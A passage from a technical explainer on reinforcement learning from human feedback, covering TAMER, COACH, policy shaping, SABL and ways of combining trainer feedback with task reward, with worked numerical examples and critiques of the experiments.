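Their feedback would also be a problem for TAMER, because an agent with a discount factor of 0 has little basis for choosing between walking towards the house and walking away from it if both earn similar praise. A low discount factor protects an agent from loops, but it doesn't help when the trainer's feedback fails to show which action is better.

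A real trainer sees one learner improve over time, so Ho and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 37 people trained a single dog for eight simulated days. The researchers scripted the dog to improve over the first five days, behave perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and walk round the loop on the eighth. This time the reward for the loop averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of the 37 participants.

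Rewards for correct steps had shrunk by then, though they were still positive. Some participants seemed to be weaning the dog off praise, which neither account fully explains. Participants' ratings of the dog's ability also closely tracked its scripted skill, with an average correlation of 0.93. Both findings fit the idea that people give feedback on changes in behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues later built this idea into COACH, which they compared with Q-learning and TAMER in simulation.

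People may still have meant their rewards as incentives and failed to notice the loop, because the scripted dog couldn't learn to exploit their rewards and so gave them little reason to reconsider. In their 2019 article, Ho and colleagues added experiments in which people taught programs that did learn, some by maximising reward and others by treating it as a comment on each action. They conclude that across all the experiments people have a strong bias towards using reward to communicate. Whether people mean their rewards as incentives or as communication, it is unsafe for an agent to add them up.

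People may also read punishment as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message. A learner that only added up harm would respond more strongly to the harmful one.

### Why did a prosthetic arm learn at 0.99?

Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Most earlier projects with human reward used 0.9 or less, including Cobot at 0.7 and Sophie at 0.75. The exception was a project by Pilarski and colleagues (2011), which used an ordinary actor-critic method and a discount factor of 0.99 to train a controller for a prosthetic arm that responds to electrical signals from the user's muscles. Knox and Stone count it among the successes, in a setting where users can't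 program and each needs a controller suited to them.

The arm's discount factor of 0.99 is misleading, though, because discounting applies per step. The frog took a step every 0.8 seconds, while the arm's controller took one every 5 milliseconds, or 200 per second. For the arm, a reward one second ahead was therefore multiplied by 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Over 0.8 seconds, the arm's discount factor comes to about 0.2, well below the 0.7 at which most agents in the episodic maze succeeded. If each step of the dog's loop took a second, a dog that discounted like the arm would value looping forever at about −0.4, so it would go indoors.

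The arm's task was also continuing, so the controller had no ending to avoid. Either this or the short horizon could have protected it from positive reward cycles. The short horizon probably mattered more. An actor-critic method learns mainly from the states it visits, and Knox and Stone's agents with that limitation did badly at high discount factors even in continuing tasks. But an arm is very different from a maze, and testing this explanation would mean training the same arm with a longer horizon.

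The arm is therefore poor evidence that standard reinforcement learning can safely plan far ahead on human reward. If a designer used the arm's discount factor of 0.99 in a robot that acts once per second, praise a minute away would still count for more than half as much as immediate praise.

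## How can a trainer's feedback be combined with a task's own reward?

TAMER agents became competent quickly in Tetris and Mountain Car, but agents that learned from environmental reward often caught up with or overtook them. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a trainer's feedback and environmental reward have opposite strengths. They call environmental reward "MDP reward". It is flawless because it defines success in the task, but it often carries little information. In chess, for example, every move before the last might earn 0, however good it was. A trainer can judge each move as it happens, but she makes mistakes, gets bored and may have low standards.

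Sophie already learned from both signals, by adding the player's rewards to the program's penalties. Knox and Stone looked for better ways to combine the two, and called the resulting methods TAMER+RL. In these methods, only the environmental reward defines the goal, and the trainer's feedback helps the agent reach it. Unlike TAMER alone, they require somebody to write a reward function.

### Eight ways to use a trained model

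In the 2010 version, the trainer finishes before the agent starts learning from environmental reward. Her training session leaves behind a fixed model, Ĥ(s,a), which predicts the reward she would give for action a in state s. A Sarsa agent then practises alone with help from the model. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of providing that help, with a number β setting its strength:

| Technique | How the agent uses Ĥ | Total reward compared with Sarsa alone |
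|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from R(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) | Better |
| Starting values | Starts with Q(s,a) ≈ βĤ(s,a) | No consistent gain |
| Q augmentation | Uses Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) both to choose actions and to update Q | Better |
| Action biasing | Uses Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) only to choose actions | Best of the eight |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, and otherwise chooses as usual | Second best |
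| Extra feature | Treats Ĥ(s,a) as one more input for predicting Q | Worse |
| Extra action | Can choose "do what Ĥ recommends" as an action | Better with one trainer's model, much worse with the other's |
| Potential | Adds β times the change in the state's highest Ĥ to the reward | Little difference |

Suppose the car in Mountain Car needs to back up to gain momentum, but its Q values are still −102 for backing up and −100 for driving forward. The model of the trainer's feedback predicts 0.8 for backing up and −0.4 for driving forward. With action biasing and a β of 10, the totals are −94 and −104, so the car backs up. It then updates its Q values from the environmental reward alone.

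For reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing, Knox and Stone multiplied β by 0.98 after every trip. This lowers a β of 10 to about 1.3 after 100 trips. If the Q values in the example hadn't changed by then, the car would drive forward. Control sharing started with a probability of 1, so Ĥ chose every action on the first trip but only about half of them by the 35th.

Each agent made 500 trips. One of the two models came from the best of the 19 people who had trained the car, and the other came from a trainer with roughly average results. Only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward than a TAMER agent that just followed the best trainer's model.

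The techniques that had beaten Sarsa alone after 500 trips were generally still ahead after 1,000, so the help gave the agents more than a head start. But Knox and Stone reported each technique at the best of four to six β values, which a designer would not know beforehand.

The starting Q values also mattered. Sarsa alone earned the most reward when they all started at 0. Every step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, so a starting value of 0 makes each action look better than it is until the agent tries it. This encourages exploration but works against the trainer's guidance. If the model leads the car to back up, experience lowers the value of backing up while the untried actions stay at 0. Starting the values at about −120 largely solved the problem, because a good trip then raised the values of the actions the trainer favoured.

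### Which techniques work in a second task?

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) repeated the Mountain Car experiment with the four most successful techniques and added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep an upright pole balanced. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained the model for this task.

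Action biasing and control sharing beat both Sarsa and the TAMER agent in both tasks, on total reward and final performance. Q augmentation also did so in cart pole, but by a significantly smaller margin. Reward shaping, which had helped in Mountain Car, made no significant difference in cart pole even at its best β. Action biasing and control sharing were also the least sensitive to the choice of β.

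Knox and Stone concluded that a model of the trainer's feedback helps most when it directly influences the agent's choice of actions, and least when it changes the updates to Q. Reward shaping affects choices only through the Q values. The agent has to learn values that include the trainer's praise, then unlearn them as the praise fades. With action biasing, the praise affects which actions the agent tries, but the agent estimates their consequences from the task itself.

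Designers still add the two rewards. *GUIDE* (2024), for instance, describes a system that converts a trainer's continuous feedback into a reward for every step and adds it to the environment's reward.

### Can human reward be a safe bonus?

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that a bonus added to the task's reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the discounted change in a potential function Φ of the state.

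Human reward is not generally potential-based. Without discounting, potential-based bonuses add up to zero around any loop (Brown University lecture slides, 2024), but the loop in Ho and colleagues' dog-training experiments earned a positive total.

In 2010, Knox and Stone turned the trainer's model into a potential by setting Φ(s) to the highest reward that the model predicted for any action in state s. This was the least influential of the eight techniques. They suggest that trainers' feedback mostly ranks the actions within a state and contains little information about which states are better. But the trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use rankings of states.

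*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain the weak result. It proves that an agent that receives potential-based bonuses learns in the same way as one without bonuses whose initial Q values are higher by Φ(s). This increase is the same for every action in a state, so the bonus does not directly favour the action that the trainer prefers.

Q augmentation gets round this by using a potential for each action. Sarsa corrects Q in proportion to an error, which becomes:

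r + γ[Q(s′,a′) + βĤ(s′,a′)] − [Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a)]

The trainer's model contributes γβĤ(s′,a′) − βĤ(s,a), which is again a discounted new potential minus an old one. If backing up is really worth −100 and the model adds 8, the learned value can settle at −108, so that the two sum to −100. Kuhlmann's soccer players could unlearn bad advice in the same way. In principle, β therefore doesn't have to fade, and Knox and Stone kept it constant for this technique.

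Reward shaping has no such correction, so its β has to fade. If β is multiplied by 0.98 after each trip, the added reward after 500 trips is about 0.00004 of its original size, and the agent is effectively learning the original task again. The 1999 theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* applies to fixed bonuses. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended it to potentials that change over time, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, but raw praise is not a potential. How quickly a bonus can change without making learning unstable is still unresolved, according to Bahrpeyma's 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

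### Letting the trainer step in at any time

A β that shrinks after every trip doesn't suit a trainer who wants to join in later. If she first gives feedback on trip 300, it will have almost no influence. Restoring β everywhere would not help either, because the model would then also influence situations she has never commented on.

Knox and Stone's 2012 method therefore gives the trainer more influence in situations like those in which she has recently trained the agent. It describes each situation by a list of features, **f**, each between 0 and 1. In Mountain Car, these indicate how close the car is to various combinations of position and speed. For every feature, the agent also keeps a trace, which records how recently training took place while that feature was active. The traces form a list **e**, and the strength of the trainer's influence is:

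β = c × (**e** · **f**) / (sum of the features)

Here c is the maximum influence. Each trace rises by 0.2 times the value of its feature while training is on, up to a limit of 1, and gradually fades while training is off.

Suppose there are only two features, with traces of 1 and 0.1, and c is 100. When the features are 0.8 and 0.2, β is 82. When they are 0.1 and 0.9, β is 19, because the trainer has recently given little feedback in such situations. If she stops training, β falls towards 0 everywhere and the agent goes back to learning from environmental reward alone.

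The gradual build-up also lets the trainer see what the agent has already learned, so she can praise the good parts and criticise the rest. Control sharing makes this harder because the agent switches abruptly between its own policy and the one it learned from her.

Knox and Stone tested action biasing and control sharing, with the trainer starting either at the beginning or after the agent had practiced alone for 20 to 25 episodes. A session took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole. All the combinations earned more reward than Sarsa on average. The lead was least clear for control sharing in cart pole after solo practice, which still earned almost twice as much as Sarsa. Training from the start gave the highest reward over the whole run.

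To test whether solo practice helped, Knox and Stone compared agents over equal numbers of episodes, counted from the start of training. Agents that had practised first did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the other. Knox and Stone call the benefit conclusive, but each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and one of the researchers was the trainer. The experiment shows that the method can work with an expert trainer, but not how a newcomer would use it.

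### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Most of these techniques require a designer to decide how much task reward a trainer's "good" should count as or, with control sharing, how often the agent follows the model of her feedback. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids both choices by treating "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Griffith's colleagues included Charles Isbell, who had worked on Cobot, and Andrea Thomaz, who had built Sophie's Kitchen.

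Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. Let d be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is:

Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With C at 0.8, each "right" label multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three labels raise them from 1:1 to 64:1, a probability of about 0.985. With C at 0.55, the same three labels give a probability of only about 0.65, and with C at 0.5 they carry no information.

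Advise also assumes that the trainer has only one best action in mind for each state, so evidence for one action counts against the others. Suppose the virtual dog has a d of 1 for up, 0 for right and −1 for left. With C at 0.8, the three actions get weights of 4, 1 and 0.25. The agent multiplies these weights by its own estimates of how likely each action is to be best:

| Action | Weight from feedback | Agent's own estimate | Combined probability |
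|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| Right | 1 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Left | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The agent gets its estimates from Bayesian Q-learning, which tracks the uncertainty of each Q value. If a state has no labels, all the weights are equal and the agent relies on its own experience. The more labels a state receives, the more they count, without a separate β.

In a review published with the paper, a NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting labels still turns them into values. This is true, but the counts measure evidence, so they don't need to be converted into points for eating food or reaching a goal.

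The assumption that each label is independent evidence is a more serious problem. A trainer who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again, so her third "right" is much weaker evidence than the formula implies. Positive bias could also distort Advise's estimates. Suppose a trainer approves of any reasonable step, as many of Ho and colleagues' participants did. If the dog has gone left ten times and up once, with praise each time, left gets over 260,000 times the weight of up just because the dog went left more often.

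### A simulated teacher and 26 human ones

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A program labelled the agent's actions in place of a human trainer, using a list of correct answers that a person had prepared. The researchers varied how often the program gave a label and how often the label was correct.

They compared Advise with versions of action biasing, reward shaping and control sharing. In these scores, 0 means no improvement over learning without feedback, and 1 means the maximum possible reward:

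| Game | Actions labelled | Labels correct | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 100% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Frogger | 100% | 100% | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Pac-Man | 50% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| Frogger | 50% | 80% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man | 10% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
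| Frogger | 10% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pac-Man | 100% | 55% | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| Frogger | 100% | 55% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

(The published table appears to have swapped the settings for the 10% and 55% cases. The order here follows its column headings and the paper's discussion.)

Advise performed best in most cases and never did much worse than learning without feedback. In Frogger, reward shaping could trap the agent in an endless loop when the human reward was above 1, a familiar problem with that method.

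The setup of the comparison favoured Advise, however. Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of C, and the simulated teacher made independent errors, as the formula assumes. They tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. They acknowledge that other settings might have done better.

They also tested inaccurate estimates of C. When labels were correct 80% of the time, an estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but it is risky when labels are rare, because a single mistaken label then counts as proof.

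Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched recordings of Pac-Man, which paused after each move so that they could mark it as correct or bad. A Q-learning agent then used these labels, with C set to 0.7, while it played 1,000 games:

| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
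|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The volunteers' labels led to better play than the simulated teacher's. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and often marked moves from others as wrong, while people could approve of several. The difference is therefore partly due to a weak simulated teacher, but the result also shows that ordinary people's labels can be good enough for the method to work.

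The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Treating silence as approval improved the agent's scores, even when Cederborg and colleagues had told people that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better. The improvement may not show what people meant by their silence, because the recorded moves were better than random ones and approving all of them would also have helped.

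Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later extended the method to continuous states in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, again relying on simulated experiments. Cederborg and colleagues used real people, but their volunteers judged fixed recordings and never saw a learner respond to their feedback. If people judge an action partly by how the learner has behaved so far, their labels for the same action could change during live training.

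## How does COACH learn when feedback depends on the learner's behaviour?

Treating the Pac-Man volunteers' silence as approval improved the agent's scores, but Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that the meaning of silence depends on the trainer. If a dog trainer gives treats and never scolds, withholding a treat is criticism, whereas silence from a trainer who scolds and never praises is approval.

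### Learning from silence

Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer's habits with three numbers. The first, ε, is the probability that she misjudges an action. The other two are the probabilities that she stays silent after an action she considers right (μ⁺) and after one she considers wrong (μ⁻). The probability of silence is then:

(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was right

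εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if the action was wrong

A trainer who praises often and rarely punishes might have μ⁺ at 0.1, μ⁻ at 0.9 and ε at 0.05. She stays silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so each silence cuts the odds that the action was right to about a sixth of what they were. An explicit "good" multiplies those odds by 19. For a trainer with the opposite habits, silence multiplies the odds by about 6. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence gives no information about the action, and SABL only counts the explicit labels for and against each action, much like Advise.

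SABL must be given μ⁺ and μ⁻ beforehand, but a second version, I-SABL, estimates them during training. Once explicit feedback has made the right action clear in some situations, I-SABL estimates how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions there, and uses those rates to interpret her silences elsewhere.

Loftin and colleagues tested how a wrong assumption about a trainer's habits affects learning, using simulated trainers in a grid world where the trainer could be teaching any of 192 policies. With a trainer who mostly praised, SABL needed about 65 steps to identify the policy when it was given the trainer's actual habits and 153 when it ignored silence. When it treated silence as approval, it usually never identified the policy. I-SABL needed about 69 steps without any information about the trainer's habits.

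In the studies with people, the agent was usually a drawing of a dog in the middle of the screen. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points along the edges, and the dog had to run to the correct edge. Each move was a separate problem, since nothing the dog did affected where the next rat appeared. Loftin and colleagues classified each session by whether the trainer gave explicit feedback more than half the time after right actions and after wrong ones. The last column below combines three of their eight studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks:

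| Trainer's habit | Volunteers' sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Praises and punishes | 93 | 446 |
| Mostly praises | 125 | 59 |
| Mostly punishes | 6 | 4 |
| Mostly stays silent | 3 | 10 |

The two groups differ too much for a designer to safely treat either as the default. The researchers had recruited some volunteers from dog-training communities, where rewarding without punishing is common. The paid workers received a bonus if their agent learned well, and the table excludes their sessions in which the agent learned less than half the task. Replacing the dog with a robot did not significantly change people's habits. Mistakes made up about 8.5% of the volunteers' explicit signals and 3.4% of the signals in the first Mechanical Turk study.

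In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the correct response to all 12 positions in 53% of sessions. Two learners that averaged numerical rewards were also tested, and the one modelled on TAMER did so in 17% of sessions and the one modelled on Cobot in 19%. SABL assumed that μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal in this study and therefore ignored silence, so learning from silence cannot explain its lead. One possible reason is that SABL used only the last signal a trainer gave for each move, which let trainers correct mistakes, while the other two learners added all the signals together.

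The second volunteer study did test the use of silence. I-SABL learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Many people dropped out of both studies, however. Only 71 of 126 volunteers in the first and 26 of 43 in the second finished training at least one agent. (The article's analysis of habits gives a combined total of 105, which doesn't match.)

I-SABL assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same. In the first volunteer study, about 85% of sessions showed the same habit in both halves. But one participant described praising every correct move at first, then only some once the dog had improved. SABL can't represent this increase in silence, because its probabilities of silence don't depend on how the learner has been behaving.

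### The same step after three different histories

Several of the same researchers then worked with James MacGlashan to test whether people's feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk to train the virtual dog from the grid task, and told them that the dog should reach the goal as fast as possible. Wang (2020), a co-author, adds in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* that the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups.

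Each participant watched the dog make three trips and responded to every step on a slider, which ran from a mild electric shock (−50) through doing nothing (0) to praise and treats (50). The researchers had scripted all the trips. The first two differed between the groups, but on the third the dog always avoided the green squares by a needlessly long route that began with a step to the left. The participants responded to that step as follows:

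| First two trips | Mean feedback on the step left | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: the same long route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest route that avoids green | −10.8 | −18 |

If feedback depended only on the square and the action, the three groups should have responded alike. The first group's feedback was more positive than either other group's (p < 0.01 for both), which is good evidence against policy-independent feedback. The evidence that people praised the improvement is weaker, because the test of whether the first group's feedback was above zero was one-sided. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

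Neither the paper nor Wang's account gives the number of participants. A rough estimate from the published averages, standard deviations and test statistics is 15 to 20 people per group.

The advantage, which measures an action against the learner's usual behaviour, fits the first group's response and predicts disapproval in the third, where the dog got worse. But in the second group the dog's behaviour did not change, so the advantage of stepping left was about zero. Yet that group gave the most negative feedback on average, although it did not differ significantly from the third group's.

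Wang suggests that trainers become disappointed when a learner shows no improvement. That seems plausible, because the scripted dog had already ignored feedback on two trips. Participants may have compared the step with the route they wanted as well as with the dog's past behaviour. Ho and colleagues propose that people comment on whether an action is correct, which fits the disapproval in the second and third groups but not the first group's response. The results therefore contradict policy independence but do not confirm the advantage model.

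Professional practice also supports modelling feedback as the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers learn from behaviour analysis to praise an action less as it becomes a habit, to give stronger feedback for larger changes, and to reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement but punish it later. Feedback equal to the advantage follows all of these patterns, so it is a reasonable model of skilled teaching, even if untrained people give feedback differently.

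### Replacing the critic with a person

In an ordinary actor-critic method, the critic's temporal-difference error serves as an estimate of the advantage. Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH, removes the critic and uses the trainer's signal instead. (An unrelated method is also called COACH. As *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes it, that method learns a policy from corrective advice, along with a second model that predicts the person's feedback and sets the size of each correction.)

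COACH's update comes from a standard result about policies with adjustable parameters, θ. If ρ is the return the agent can expect from the start, the direction in which to change θ to increase ρ is:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a)

Here π(s,a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇π(s,a) is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. The weight d(s) measures how often the agent visits s under its current policy, with later visits counting less. The formula pushes the policy towards each action in proportion to its Q value.

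The agent can't calculate this whole sum, but it samples from it by acting. Since it already takes each action with probability π(s,a), it has to divide by that probability to avoid counting its favourite actions twice:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

If the feedback f equals Q(s,a), these updates follow the gradient on average. Subtracting a number v(s) that is the same for every action in the state doesn't change that average, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and so their gradients ∇π(s,a) add up to zero. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) gives the advantage.

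The convergence claim is that if the trainer's feedback for each action averages Q(s,a) − v(s) under the learner's current policy, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer therefore has to keep track of the learner's habits and judge each action by what would happen if the learner then kept its current behaviour.

Under this claim, the trainer can be generally encouraging or generally harsh, as long as she is equally so towards every action in a state. The second group's negative feedback is therefore compatible with convergence, even though it doesn't match the advantage. But the differences in feedback between actions must still be correct. The dog experiment can't show whether trainers get these differences right, because it compared feedback on only one action after each history. Uniform praise is also harmless only on average. In a short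 session, it can strengthen whichever action the agent happens to try first.

### Why does praise change a settled habit so little?

Suppose the dog at the start square chooses only between up and left. It keeps a preference number for each, and the probability of going up depends on the difference between them, D:

π(up) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴰ)

For this kind of policy, a signal f for going up changes D by 2αf(1 − π(up)). A signal for going left changes D by −2αfπ(up). With α set to 1 for illustration, one signal has these effects:

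| Chance of going up beforehand | What happens | Chance of going up afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Dog goes up, trainer gives +1 | 73% |
| 95% | Dog goes up, trainer gives +1 | 95.5% |
| 95% | Dog goes up, trainer gives −1 | 94.5% |
| 95% | Dog goes left, trainer gives +1 | 74% |

The same reward has a large effect while the dog is undecided and very little effect once it has formed a habit. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage would also give less praise by then. With the earlier Q values of 7.3 for up and 5.9 for left, the advantage of going up is 0.7 when the dog chooses evenly and only 0.07 when it goes up 95% of the time. If the trainer stops giving feedback, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change, so she doesn't need to announce that training is over.

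The third and fourth rows show a drawback. Punishing a wrong habit has almost no effect, and the quickest way to change it is to wait for the dog to do something else and praise that. But a single mistaken reward for a rare action can do a lot of damage. By contrast, a TAMER trainer who wants the agent to try something new can disapprove of its usual choice.

### Feedback that arrives late

The update assumes that the trainer responds to each action before the next one. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted to train a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, so their practical version, Real-time COACH, credits a signal to what the robot did six steps earlier, or about 0.2 seconds. An *eligibility trace*, e, spreads the credit further back:

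e ← λe + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

θ ← θ + α f e

Here s and a are the state and action from six steps ago, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the influence of older actions fades. When λ is 0, a signal affects only one action. When λ is 0.95, an action half a second older than the latest one in the trace has about 46% as much influence, and an action two seconds older has about 5%.

The robot kept two traces and chose between them according to which button the trainer pressed. Signals of +1 and −1 used a λ of 0.95, while a signal of +4 used 0.9999. With the longer trace, an action from two minutes earlier still has about 70% of its original influence, so a trainer who pressed +4 praised nearly everything the robot had done in a short session.

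If the feedback is the advantage, a long trace adds noise but doesn't, on average, distort the credit for earlier actions, because the advantages of future actions average zero under the current policy. Shah and colleagues use this fact in a proof. But if the trainer praises every correct step, a long trace adds up the praise much as ordinary reinforcement learning sums rewards, and positive reward cycles could return.

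Shah and colleagues also found that COACH doesn't match the formula it is based on. The formula gives less weight to later visits, but COACH gives an update at step 10 the same weight as one at the start. With one-step reward as feedback, COACH therefore acts as if the discount factor were 1. In their example, going right earns 10, while going left earns 4 and then another 10. At a discount factor of 0.5, going right is worth 10 and going left is worth 9, but COACH would learn to go left.

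Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start of the attempt. They prove that E-COACH converges under consistent feedback, whether the feedback is one-step rewards, right-or-wrong labels or advantages. They argue that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under the first two types, but they expect it to converge under advantage feedback.

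### Three learners and three simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on an 8-by-5 version of the dog's grid. The agent had to get from one corner to another along the same edge, but the six squares between them were ones to avoid. A program supplied one of three kinds of feedback:

- *Task feedback* was +5 at the goal, −1 for a square to avoid and 0 otherwise.
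- *Action feedback* added +1 for every step that matched an optimal policy.
- *Improvement feedback* was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy.

They ran each combination 99 times and stopped any trip that took 1,000 steps:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor with no trace, reasonable with λ at 0.9 |
| Action | Performed poorly | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
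| Improvement | Poor for most of training, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 trips | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs timed out on all 100 trips | Best |

With action feedback, Q-learning fell into the familiar loops. At its discount factor of 0.99, endlessly stepping back for 0 and forward again for +1 is worth about 50, while entering the goal is worth 5. Shah and colleagues, however, found that Q-learning coped well with right-or-wrong labels on a 10-by-10 grid. In their theoretical argument, they sum the labels over infinitely many steps, so it doesn't cover tasks in which reaching the goal ends the praise.

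The paper doesn't explain why TAMER failed so often on improvement feedback. One possibility is that the advantage is calculated as if the learner will return to its usual behaviour after the current step. If an agent paces back and forth far from the goal, one step in the right direction followed by more pacing still doesn't reach the goal, so the step's advantage is close to zero, even though a person would probably praise it. COACH's policy always gives every action some chance, so the agent can still reach the goal and the advantages stay informative.

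The printed formula for the TAMER agent also differs from the usual one. It changes the prediction by αf instead of by α times the difference between the feedback and the prediction. If the program matched the formula, the agent was adding up feedback instead of learning to predict it. The agent also took random actions 20% of the time, which Knox and Stone's agents did not. The 29% is therefore weak evidence of how often standard TAMER would fail.

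Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH worked with the widest range of feedback, but only after the researchers lengthened its trace for task feedback. Its clearest win also depended on feedback from a program that could read the learner's exact policy, which no human trainer can do.

### Five behaviours in under two minutes each

MacGlashan and colleagues then used Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could drive forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. The trainer gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller and could pause training. He or she couldn't see the robot's input, which was a set of hand-designed measurements of where a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder appeared in the camera image. (Deep COACH, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), later learned from raw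 pixels.)

The researchers trained five behaviours with the same settings, and also tried to teach them with TAMER:

| Behaviour | What the robot should do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from a near ball and turn away from a distant one | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Drive to the ball | Learned | Learned |
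| Alternate | Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Drive to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train with COACH, including time spent checking that it worked. Nexi's behaviours took between 5 and 27 minutes of active training with TAMER, but the robots, tasks and trainers were different, so those times don't show that COACH is faster.

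For the cylinder task, the trainer used a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and then pressed +4. The long trace credited the whole approach, and the robot afterwards drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER could not credit the whole approach because it spread each signal only over actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. It failed here more because of this short window than because of how it treats praise, and a TAMER trainer would normally reward the steps along the way.

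The trainer was a co-author who deliberately praised behaviours less as the robot learned them, a strategy that suits COACH but causes problems for TAMER. The results are qualitative, with no success rates or repeated trials by different people. The robot used a variant of COACH that changes the preference for an action directly instead of following the gradient of the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues chose this variant because it responds faster to feedback, but their convergence argument covers only the original update. The study shows that an expert can use COACH to train a robot quickly from noisy camera input, but not how well an owner without that expertise would do.

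### How can praise make TAMER forget?

With TAMER, the robot tended to forget earlier behaviours as it learned new ones. In the alternate task, the trainer first taught it how to respond to the ball and then to the cylinder. By the end, it had forgotten part of the first lesson and drifted off course on its way back to the ball.

MacGlashan and colleagues attribute this to TAMER treating feedback as an example of the correct reward, and they built a test to show the problem. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay still by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, then taught it to drive forward when the cylinder was alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward.

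In a simplified version, TAMER has one weight for each combination of object and action, and it adds up the weights of the objects it can see. Suppose that the rapid presses have taught it to expect a reward of 5 for staying near the ball, and that it expects 4.5 for driving forward when it sees the cylinder. The other weights are 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. With both objects in view, a single reward of 1 for staying is 4 less than TAMER expected, so each of the two weights for staying falls by 0.4:

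| With both objects in view | Prediction for staying | Prediction for driving forward | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 | Stay |
| After a reward of 1 for staying | 4.6 − 0.4 = 4.2 | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 | Drive forward |

The trainer meant "yes, that's right", but the update used the signal as a downward correction. Under COACH, the same reward would have made staying more likely, because the direction of the change depends only on whether the feedback is positive or negative.

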